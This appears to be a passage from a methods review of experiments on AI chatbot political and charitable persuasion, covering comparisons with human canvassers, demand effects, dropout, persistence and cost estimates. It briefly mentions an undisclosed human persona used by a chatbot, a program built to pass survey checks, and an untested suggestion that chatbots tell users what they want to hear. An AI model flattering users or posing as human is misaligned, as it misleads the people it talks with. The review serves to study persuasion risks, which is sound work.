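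| | Words per message | Average turns | Approximate words per conversation | Checkable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 37 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 6.4 | 350 | 12 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 280 | About 5 |

Restricted AI's messages were close in length to the debaters', but it wrote roughly a quarter more words overall because its conversations had more turns. The experiment also changed message length and reply delay together, so it can't show whether AI gained more from writing longer messages or from replying immediately.

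Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because it fits more claims into a conversation. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restrictions also lowered persuadees' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the chat fell roughly half as much.

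This explanation fits the tie with the coached debaters less well. Cutting AI's claims to a third made it 4.2 points less persuasive, but the debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the restricted AI and were just as persuasive. In an analysis of all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) includes zero. The number of claims probably matters, but each claim may be more persuasive when a human makes it.

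Making more claims did not necessarily mean making more accurate ones. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Persuadees were also poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims correlated only weakly (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

### Raising money for Save the Children

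The fourth experiment tested AI at the canvassers' own job, raising money for charity. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants had a text conversation with one of 18 canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a non-political topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did, so most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

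The abstract describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers knew the cause but were working in an unfamiliar setting, typing to strangers about a £1 bonus. This is a poor test of how well they could persuade someone in person to become a regular donor.

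### What makes a contest fair

Whether AI should have to write at human speed depends on the purpose of the comparison. A campaign choosing who will answer its text messages should compare people with unrestricted AI, because speed is part of what it would be paying for. Restricting the AI is more suitable for finding out who argues better with the same number of words. The results support the claim that unrestricted AI is more persuasive than people, but not the claim that it argues better at equal length. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues are consistent with this, since GPT-4 had to be brief and did not significantly outperform humans unless it had personal information.

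Some of the rules slowed the human persuaders more than a real campaign would. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and humans could not type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff can paste in prepared answers, but nobody in these experiments had a library of well-researched paragraphs, which would let a debater send 300 words almost immediately. The experiments also did not test people who used AI to draft their replies, who may be the most realistic rivals to a chatbot working alone.

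Typing particularly handicaps human persuaders. A reply of 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. By speaking, they could say almost 240 words in the same time, not far short of the AI's average message. A spoken contest would remove most of the difference in speed, since an AI voice also has to talk at a pace that people can follow.

Human persuaders would not necessarily beat AI if they could speak instead of write. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, and in which high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But human debaters were no longer at a disadvantage when AI had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, so the existing results are a poor guide to telephone calls or doorstep conversations.

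The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A friend, a doctor or a local councillor brings trust that paid preparation cannot supply. Much political persuasion happens between people who know each other, but none of these experiments compared AI with someone the participant already knew.

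## Whether the measured change is sincere and lasting

A participant who moves from 40 to 52 on an opinion scale after talking with a chatbot may have changed their mind, or they may have answered to please the researchers or without paying much attention. The people most annoyed by the chat may have left before the final questions, and some of the remaining participants may be bots. Random assignment alone doesn't solve these problems, because each can affect the persuasive group differently from the control group.

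### Demand effects

If one participant in five politely adds 10 points to their answer, the average rises by 2 points although nobody has changed their mind. A control conversation about an unrelated topic, such as dogs, doesn't correct for this, because it gives participants no position to go along with. Comparing two chatbots that argue opposite sides can double the error, because each group may politely shift its answers towards the side it heard. Participants who resent being pushed can also bias the result in the opposite direction.

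Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how far people help researchers in this way by repeating five political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one experiment, participants read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Before the experiment began, the researchers gave randomly chosen participants a hint about its purpose or told them the hypothesis explicitly. They also offered some of them money for answers that fitted the hypothesis.

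On average, the effects did not grow once participants knew the hypothesis, as would be expected if they wanted to please the researchers. Offering money made a difference in some of the experiments, but not when Mummolo and Peterson pooled them all.

They suggest two reasons why online experiments might resist demand effects. Participants see only one version of the materials, so they struggle to work out what the researchers are comparing, and many may not care to help the researchers. The first reason hardly applies when a chatbot argues for one side for nine minutes. The second still applies, and the participants who knew the hypothesis are a fair guide to how people who have guessed it would respond. But those participants were responding to short survey materials, and people may be more inclined to agree with a conversation partner than with a news article.

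*Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses Gaurav Sood's objection that participants in Mummolo and Peterson's study may have ignored the hypothesis because they were not paying attention. People who chat with a model have to read its messages and reply, so they are probably more attentive than typical survey respondents and better able to act on what they notice. The study's result is therefore somewhat less reassuring for chatbot studies than for ordinary survey experiments.

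Asking the same question before and after the chat makes the purpose even more obvious. It could also make people stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide real persuasion. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes both concerns and an influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found that asking beforehand made estimates much more precise without biasing the average effect.

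Answers to related questions provide another check on sincerity. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, the opposing chatbots left participants 2.9 points apart in candidate preference, but only 0.0 points apart in their feelings towards the Democrats and 0.3 in their feelings towards the Republicans. Someone trying to please a pro-Harris chatbot could have rated the Democrats more warmly too. The similar party ratings are only weak evidence of sincerity, since a polite participant might adjust only the answer the conversation was about.

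### Telling participants that the chatbot was human

In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot introduced itself to some participants as Claude, an AI assistant, and to others as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. The difference between the two groups on the immigration index was 0.00 scale points (standard error 0.033), and after five weeks it was 0.018 (standard error 0.038). Converted to a 100-point scale, the later difference could plausibly lie between 1.4 points in favour of the AI introduction and 2.3 points in favour of the human one.

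The effect therefore did not depend much on whom participants were told they were talking to. If the main cause had been trust in a supposedly neutral machine, Claude should have done clearly better, and if it had been politeness towards another person, Nicole should have. The two influences could still have cancelled each other out.

The test provides no evidence about whether participants answered to please the researchers. Both groups heard the same side of the argument and answered the same questions, so a demand effect would have raised both averages equally and left the difference between them at zero.

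It is also uncertain whether participants believed that Nicole was a real person. The appendix prints her greeting after the label "AI Assistant:", and if participants saw this label, many probably knew that she was a chatbot. The two versions differed in other ways too. Claude wrote a median of 286 words per conversation and Nicole 233, and as a teacher, Nicole may have had special credibility on education.

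In their contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. They also didn't ask participants to guess, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

### Inattentive answers

Random answers shrink the measured effect. If a tenth of participants answer at random, a true effect of 10 points will appear as 9. Inattention therefore can't explain a large positive effect, although it can hide a small difference between two chatbots.

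Attention checks work best before the conversation. A tedious conversation can make people stop paying attention, so if researchers exclude those who fail a check given after it, they may unbalance the groups.

When Lin and colleagues excluded the 2.8% of their US sample who had failed an attention check, the gap in candidate preference rose from 2.9 to 3.0 points. If those people had answered at random, excluding them would raise the gap by just under 0.1 points. The result is consistent with that, but the change is too small to prove anything.

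In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of 707 policy stances, participants typically continued the conversation well beyond the two turns required for their fee, which the researchers reasonably take as a sign that they were engaged.

### Dropout during long conversations

People can leave a chat with one click, and those who dislike the argument have more reason to leave. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 0.8% of the people assigned to Claude and 2.3% of those assigned to Nicole had no final answers, compared with 0.2% of the control group. In their second experiment, the highest rate of missing final answers was 2.9%, for the conversation about transgender people's access to toilets.

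Researchers can estimate how much dropout could bias a result by assuming the worst. Suppose that everyone who left the two chatbot groups would have opposed in-state tuition, and everyone who left the control group would have supported it. The chatbot's effect on support for that policy, 15.5 percentage points, would fall by less than 2 points, so dropout during the session can't explain the result.

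A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked when people had left the conversations, since those who stayed might be more open to AI. In the published supplement, Lin and colleagues report that 164 of the 1,694 Canadians who had answered the first questions (9.7%) did not finish. In Poland, 262 of 2,380 people (11%) did not finish. The rate did not differ significantly between the opposing chatbots in either country.

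Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias when both groups hear a persuasive argument. If Carney's opponents quit the pro-Carney chatbot as often as Poilievre's opponents quit the pro-Poilievre one, the rates would match, but each group would be left with too many people who already liked the candidate their chatbot supported.

Lin and colleagues therefore also compared the people who finished in each group. The Canadian groups were similar on 21 of 22 characteristics measured before the conversation and differed slightly more on gender. This makes it unlikely that the groups lost people with different starting opinions, but those who left may still have reacted differently to the chat than those who stayed with the same starting opinion. If everyone who left had kept their original preference, the Canadian gap would have been roughly 9 points instead of 10.

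Many more people drop out before follow-up surveys. Five weeks after the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 35% of the chatbot groups, 36% of the video group and 32% of the control group did not return. Those who did were about two years older on average than the original sample, and 68% of them were white, compared with 61% originally.

Reweighting can correct for differences like these. Suppose a study starts with equal numbers of younger and older participants, and half of the younger and 80% of the older participants return. Reweighting counts each younger person who returns as two people and each older person as 1.25, which restores the original balance. If the remaining effect is 1 point among the younger participants and 4 among the older ones, the unweighted average is 2.8 points and the weighted average is 2.5. Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured,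 such as how much a participant enjoyed the chat.

Researchers can calculate bounds without knowing why people dropped out, but the bounds can be too wide to be useful. Given the dropout after five weeks, the best and worst cases for the effect on tuition support would be 67 percentage points apart. Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are narrower because they rest on the assumption that the treatment affects dropout in only one direction. If the persuasive chat can only make people less likely to return, the control group still includes some people who would have dropped out if assigned to the chatbot.

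In this case, the extra people would be about 3.8% of the control group's respondents. Nobody knows who they are, so the researcher calculates the effect twice, first removing that share from the most favourable answers, then instead from the least favourable. The two results would be only about 4 points apart, and both would be above zero, like the original estimate of 6.9 points. Both results apply only to people who would have returned from either group.

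Hackenburg and colleagues also used Lee bounds to correct for dropout in their contest between AI and humans, where 3.5% to 5.0% of matched participants left before the main outcome was measured.

### Automated respondents

Some fake participants are people rather than bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found online networks where people share ways of getting into paid surveys, and posts selling survey workers' identification numbers. Litman concluded that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

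Language models can make fake survey respondents more convincing. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that poses as a person and completes surveys autonomously. It passed data-quality checks, such as instructions to follow and logic puzzles, 99.8% of the time. It also got past "reverse shibboleth" questions, which a model can answer but most people can't, so a correct answer indicates a machine.

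This shows that automated respondents can escape detection, but it doesn't show that they are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate the threat and treat separate risks as one. One of these critics works for the recruitment website Prolific, and another used to advise it.

Prolific also funded a study of actual contamination, which used the company's own detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human had probably not written. At a thirteenth company, the tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The choice of supplier may therefore matter a great deal, though neither figure would include responses from a program that evaded the tool.

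In a persuasion study, automated respondents could bias the result in either direction. As the simulated elections showed, some models posing as voters barely respond to arguments and others change their minds far more than people do. If the true effect on people is 9 points, the measured effect would be:

| Share of automated respondents | If they don't move | If they move 40 points |
|---|---|---|
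| 1% | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 16% | 7.6 | 14.0 |

At 1%, the error is smaller than most studies could detect, but at 16% it could be larger than the difference between GPT-4o and a much weaker model. Checks for incoherent writing, such as the GPT-4 screening Hackenburg and colleagues used, won't catch a respondent that writes well. They later disabled copy and paste, which stops people from pasting in a chatbot's answers but may not stop a program that types.

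### Follow-up surveys and the persistence share

To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers ask participants the same questions again weeks or months later. The persistence share is the effect at that point divided by the effect straight after the conversation:

| Study and outcome | Delay | Straight after | Later | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o, ten stances | One month | 8.8 pp | About 3.2 pp | 36% |
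| Same study, longer list of stances | One month | 9.0 pp | About 3.8 pp | 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidate preference | Over a month | 2.9 points | About 0.8 points | 26%, or 34% by another method |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration index | Five weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points | 57% |
| Same study, in-state tuition | Five weeks | 13 pp | 5 pp | 38% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI in the contest with humans | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
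| Same study, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

Even when a high share of an effect persists, the lasting effect may be small. The 57% that persisted in Chen and colleagues' study was about 5 points on a 100-point scale, while 57% of the American gap in candidate preference would be less than 2 points.

The share is also less certain than either of the effects it compares, because it combines the errors in both. For the immigration index, its approximate 95% interval is 38% to 76%. The figures from Chen and colleagues compare different sets of people, since the first effect includes everyone and the second only those who returned. In their contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by calculating both effects from the same conversations.

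### Two persistence shares from one conversation

The two figures from Chen and colleagues come from the same participants. On the index, the chatbot kept

0.206 ÷ 0.363 = 57%

of its effect. For the share of people who supported in-state tuition, the figures in the main text give

5 ÷ 13 = 38%

The appendix lists larger effects for that question, 15.5 percentage points falling to 6.9, so 45% of the effect remained. The main text's figures are closer to the three-policy averages of 12.4 and 5.3 points. The other two policies kept 37% and 45% of their effects, so with either set of figures, the effects on individual policies faded more than the effect on the index.

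The way each measure counts change could explain this. Suppose someone moves from "disagree" to "agree" and then slips back to neutral. On the five-point scale, they have kept half the change, but they no longer count as a supporter. Chance could also account for much of the difference.

Depending on the outcome measure, a researcher could honestly report that most of the chatbot's effect lasted five weeks or that most of it had disappeared. The shares of the video's effect that remained were almost the same as the chatbot's, at 56% on the index and 45% on tuition, so this experiment gives no sign that chatbot persuasion fades unusually fast.

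### Why Lin and colleagues have two estimates

Lin and colleagues' main estimate, "about a third", comes from comparing each person's later change with their immediate change:

later opinion − first opinion = a + b × (opinion straight after − first opinion) + c × first opinion + error

The value of b is 1 if people keep all of their immediate change and 0 if they keep none of it. The estimate was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. About 16% of participants did not return, and assuming they all went back to their first answer lowers the estimate to 0.25.

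They chose this method because a small effect is hard to detect after it has shrunk. In their simulations, the regression found a significant effect in 85% of the scenarios, while comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up did so in 41%.

However, the simulations assume that the chatbot caused all of the immediate change. Real participants also change their answers because they misread a question or have thought more about the election, and b is affected by how long those changes last. The regression also needs to include the first opinion, because if someone's first answer was 5 points too low by accident, both changes measured from it will be 5 points too large, as if a real change had lasted.

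Without this control, the estimate for voting likelihood rises from 0.39 to 0.55 among Harris supporters and from 0.44 to 0.56 among Trump supporters, although the supplement describes the results as virtually identical. The supplement gives 0.72 for candidate preference, but this is probably a copying error, because the number and its interval are identical to those of a different analysis reported just before it.

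Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids these problems. In that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not significantly different from zero. The estimate is imprecise, though, and is also compatible with more than half of the effect remaining.

Such ratios can be unstable, as in the results for the vote question. At follow-up, the gap in Harris's vote share was 2.97 percentage points, or 97% of its original size, while the gap in Trump's was 0.04 points, or 2%. Nothing about the conversations suggests that they should have had a lasting effect on one candidate's vote and none on the other's.

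Lin and colleagues also asked returning participants what they remembered of the conversation. Those who recalled something did not keep significantly more of their change than those who recalled nothing, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable difference.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part in their contests between AI and human persuaders. In the three experiments on policy attitudes, 2,782 people responded, about 69% of the original participants. Most of them answered ten months after their conversation.

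AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4), and this lead remained after reweighting and bounding. But the intervals are too wide to establish that AI kept a larger share of its effect than the humans did.

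If a persuasive effect shrank by the same proportion each month, and 40% remained after one month, only about 1% would remain after five. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained, which suggests that effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly, although the models, issues and participants differed from those in the one-month studies.

The follow-up was not preregistered, and its estimate of the lasting effect may be too low. Because participants could take part in several of the experiments, someone in the control group for an issue in one experiment might have had a persuasive conversation about the same issue in a later one.

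About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 pence originally. However, some people may have felt that they had already given, so the result tests repeat giving more than whether people still cared about the charity.

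### Whether lasting change rules out demand effects

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is convincing for the part of the effect that lasts. After ten months, few people will remember which number they chose or which side the chatbot argued for, and the follow-up gives them no new argument to agree with.

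Participants may report a change of opinion out of politeness. This explanation is less convincing if the change is still present a month later, but a polite answer could last that long if participants remember roughly what they said and repeat it to seem consistent. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study of framing effects by Druckman and Leeper, who asked their key question only in the final survey because they feared that participants would otherwise feel pressure to hold stable opinions.

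The follow-up shows that some of the original change was sincere, but not how much. The 12.9 points might have been 12 points of real persuasion and 0.9 of politeness, or 6 and 6.9, and either mix could have left 1.9 points months later. The 11 points that disappeared were not necessarily insincere, since real changes of opinion also fade as people forget the arguments or hear the other side.

Researchers could test for this more directly by manipulating the demand itself. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem, but they also review techniques for bounding it. Before a persuasive chat, researchers could tell some participants that they expect the conversation to raise support for the policy, and others that they expect it to lower support. If the two groups ended up equally persuaded,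 the wish to please would be unlikely to explain the effect. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculations, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,300 people per group, well within the size of the existing studies.

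## From paid surveys to real campaigns and everyday chatbot use

Even when a survey records a sincere and lasting change of opinion, the participants were paid to take part. Outside a survey, most voters would never start a political conversation with a chatbot, and those who did could leave whenever they liked. Chatbot experiments therefore have limited ecological validity, the degree to which a study's conditions match those in which people normally encounter political persuasion.

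### What a paid survey leaves out

| Missing from the survey | What happens instead | Probable effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to take part | Payment brings in people who would never answer a political chatbot | Much too high for the whole electorate, unclear for people who would choose to talk |
| Distraction | Participants have to stay on the page and reply | Too high |
| Rival messages | Participants hear one side and answer straight away | Usually too high |
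| Attacks on the source | Nobody warns participants that the chatbot is biased | Too high |
| Repeated contact | Participants usually discuss an issue once | Too low if later conversations add to the first |

The first omission probably matters most, because only about one voter in a hundred may reply to a campaign's chatbot. Those who reply could be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants, since some are undecided and want information, while others are committed opponents who want an argument. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that participants from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

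Paid participants often do more than the survey requires. In *DeliberationBench*, they had to send at least two messages but sent 6.6 on average, and 72% called the conversation enjoyable. The researchers take this as a sign that the chats somewhat resembled ones people might choose to have. Because participants were required to start the chat, these results are better evidence that people will continue a conversation than that they would begin one themselves.

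Repeated contact could make the real effect larger than the survey estimate. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk with AI, since its lead over human persuaders had shrunk so much after several months. Suppose that a monthly conversation adds 9 points to someone's support for a policy, and that 40% of the accumulated effect remains a month later. The effect just after each conversation would then approach

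9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 15 points

In practice it would probably be lower, because later conversations would repeat some of the same arguments.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of exposure in their comparison between chatbots and campaign videos. In their first experiment, both had raised support for in-state college tuition by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The researchers used that figure to estimate what each method would cost outside the survey:

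cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ effect per person reached

For the video, they considered YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. Survey participants had instructions to watch carefully, which YouTube viewers don't, so the researchers asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05:

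$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

For the chatbot, they recruited people through two advertising campaigns on Meta and also calculated the cost of using Prolific:

| Recruitment | Spending and result | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $199.74 for 55 conversations | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $264.35 for 102 conversations | $2.64 | $53 |
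| Prolific | Participant payment and fees | $2.39 | $48 |

The costs per conversation include about 5 cents for running the model. A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports the tuition policy five weeks later. Chen and colleagues also describe the result as a cost per vote, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's vote would change.

The Meta figures come from small trials. The $74 estimate is based on only 55 conversations, and chance alone gives it a 95% interval of about $57 to $98. The researchers also counted conversations in which the user sent only one message. Of the 102 people in the paid trial, 73 sent at least two messages, and counting only those people raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

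The audience for a chatbot is also limited. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so reaching all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid advertisement, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, 1.1 million conversations would persuade about 57,000 voters. This estimate may be too high, because a university ran the advertisements, and people tend to respond better to universities than to other organisations.

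YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million viewers, which implies 21,000 persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues conclude that conventional campaigning is much easier to scale, although by their own estimates the chatbot on Meta would persuade more voters than the video on YouTube.

### The assumption behind the $100

The price comparison and these totals both depend on an assumption by Chen and colleagues that the video would keep 1% of its survey effect and the chatbot 100%. They acknowledge treating the two methods differently and call for better estimates. The assumption is cautious for a risk assessment, because it makes the chatbot harder to dismiss as harmless, but it also makes $100 a very high estimate for the video.

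If the same share of the survey effect remains for both methods, the costs are:

| Share of survey effect that remains | Video | Chatbot, through Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues compare the video's cost in the first row with the chatbot's in the last. Within any one row, the chatbot costs about 48 times as much as the video, because a conversation costs $2.39 and a view costs 5 cents. If the video kept more than about 2% of its effect, it would be cheaper than even a chatbot that kept all of its effect. The experts' median for the video is 14%, so the video would be cheaper whatever share the chatbot keeps.

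The $100 estimate also depends on the price practitioners gave for YouTube advertising. Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. At those prices, a video that kept only 1% of its effect would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter.

Assuming that the chatbot and the video keep equal shares of their effects may underestimate the chatbot's effect. The experts gave their opinion only about YouTube advertisements, and someone who clicks on an advertisement and types a message is more likely to read the reply than a YouTube viewer is to watch the screen. The chatbot should therefore keep a larger share of its effect, but it would need a share 48 times as large as the video's to match the video's cost.

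Using 14% for both also reverses the order of the totals. The YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000 people, while showing the Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would persuade about 8,000. The researchers' conclusion about scale is therefore more convincing with equal shares than with the shares they used.

Newer models change the comparison only slightly. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the chatbots' effect on tuition was about 1.5 times the video's, which would cut the chatbot's relative cost by a third. Recruitment makes up almost all of that cost, so cheaper recruitment would lower it far more than a more persuasive model would. People who already use chatbots cost nothing to recruit, but most of them are talking with a model that has no instructions to persuade.

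### Influence without instructions to persuade

When nobody has told a model which side to support, researchers need another way to decide what counts as influence. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the model's own answers to political questions for this purpose.

They first asked 31 models to vote on 495 bills from the 2023–24 US Congress, decide 59 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. On the main partisan dimension, the models fell between Democratic and Republican legislators. Compared with ordinary voters, they were closer to Democrats. But these averages combined strongly liberal and strongly conservative answers. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave very liberal answers on immigration and abortion and very conservative ones on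 gun control and policing.

The researchers then recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and asked each four policy questions on different topics. For each question, the researchers randomized whether the participant could consult a chatbot. The chatbot ran on a model whose answers on that topic were extreme, but participants didn't see those answers. The outcome was 1 if the participant gave the same answer as the model and 0 otherwise.

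Measuring agreement with a chatbot differs from measuring a shift to the left or right, as an invented example shows. A chatbot favours looser gun laws and higher immigration, and 100 people discuss each topic with it. On each topic, 50 people would agree with its position without the chatbot, and 55 agree after talking to it. Agreement has risen by 5 percentage points on both. On a left–right scale, the five people who moved right on guns would cancel out the five who moved left on immigration.

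In the experiment, access to the chatbot raised agreement with the model by 5.0 percentage points (approximate interval 2.3 to 7.7). The effect was largest on policing (8 points) and immigration (7 points). About two-thirds of participants' messages asked for information, and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's own position. This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the mock ballot by Potter and colleagues, because in the mock ballot the researchers instructed the models to include their opinions.

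The effect is smaller than in the 2026 benchmark, where models told to persuade raised agreement by about 14 points on the minimum wage and 20 on tuition. The studies used different questions and models, so the gap gives only a rough estimate of how much the instructions add.

The comparison group is a weakness because participants with a chatbot had to spend at least three minutes on the question and typically spent almost four, while those without one typically spent 16 seconds. The 5 points may therefore include the effect of thinking about the question for longer. Thinking longer could have moved people towards the model's answer or away from it, and a control conversation on another topic wouldn't have separated this effect from the chatbot's. It would have been better to give the comparison group a few minutes with balanced written information.

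The researchers also chose models with extreme views, so the average chatbot would probably have less influence. However, the measure could miss some influence, because the researchers determined each model's position by asking it to pretend to be a US voter. If the model leaned the other way in conversation, as it might have, a participant who accepted its arguments would have counted as disagreeing with it.

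Each extra question to the chatbot was associated with a little over 1 percentage point more agreement. Participants chose how many questions to ask, so this doesn't show that longer conversations are more persuasive. People who found the chatbot convincing may have asked it more questions. Contrary to their expectations, the researchers found no clear difference in the effect by political interest, news consumption or familiarity with language models.

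### Deliberation as a standard

Measuring agreement with a model shows which way people's views moved, but not whether the change was for the better. A chatbot that explains a complicated policy accurately may change someone's view in a way they would welcome. *DeliberationBench* therefore compares the chatbot's influence with that of a process many people already regard as fair.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s. Randomly selected citizens answer questions about several policy proposals. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same questions again. The average change on each proposal shows how public opinion might change if people had time to consider the subject.

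The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The proposals cover taxes, benefits, elections, climate policy and rules for chatbots. The 4,088 participants in the new experiment came from Prolific. Those in the treatment group discussed a set of related proposals with one of six models, which acted as a discussion partner with no assigned side. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll.

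The two sets of changes were positively associated, both for the proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). In the control group, which chatted about travel, the association was not significant. This suggests that discussing the proposals caused the association, but the control group was only a third as large as the treatment group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be more convincing.

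A positive association also doesn't mean that the chatbot and the poll moved people in the same direction on every proposal. In this invented example, the figures are average changes on a 0–10 scale:

| Proposal | Deliberative Poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Second | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Third | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Both chatbots have a correlation of 1 with the poll. Chatbot A moved people in the same direction as deliberation did, but less far. Chatbot B increased support for the third proposal, whereas deliberation had reduced it. Researchers therefore need to look at the individual changes as well as the correlation.

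*DeliberationBench* also found that the spread of opinions changed differently in the polls and the chats. The standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although the chats' difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the chats.

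The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy), but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that participants in a Deliberative Poll meet people who disagree with them, while chatbot users don't talk with other citizens.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some conversations much higher than others. For instance, GPT-5 received lower ratings than the other models on most questions, but its effect on opinion was not clearly different.

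The researchers acknowledge that deliberation has limits as a standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. Polls can also become outdated, which is why the researchers left out immigration. And a chatbot might move people differently from a poll because it gives them better information. For these reasons, the researchers advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large differences one at a time.

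### When people think the chatbot is biased

In most of these experiments, participants had no particular reason to distrust the chatbot, but political opponents would try to give them one. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested two versions of the partisan warning that made ChatGPT less effective at correcting economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The weaker version told participants that the model's training data favoured the other party. The stronger version also described political donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

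| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| Lighter partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% interval for the stronger warning is 16% to 40%. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general statement that AI systems can be biased, so the political direction of the supposed bias seems to matter. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34% abandoned it after a conversation without a warning, compared with 22% after a conversation with the stronger warning.

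The 28% may understate the share of persuasion the warning removed. The researchers selected people who agreed with a misconception, and all of them had a conversation. Some would have agreed less the second time even without one, through regression to the mean. If this accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation would have contributed 1.0 point, and the warning would have removed 34% of that.

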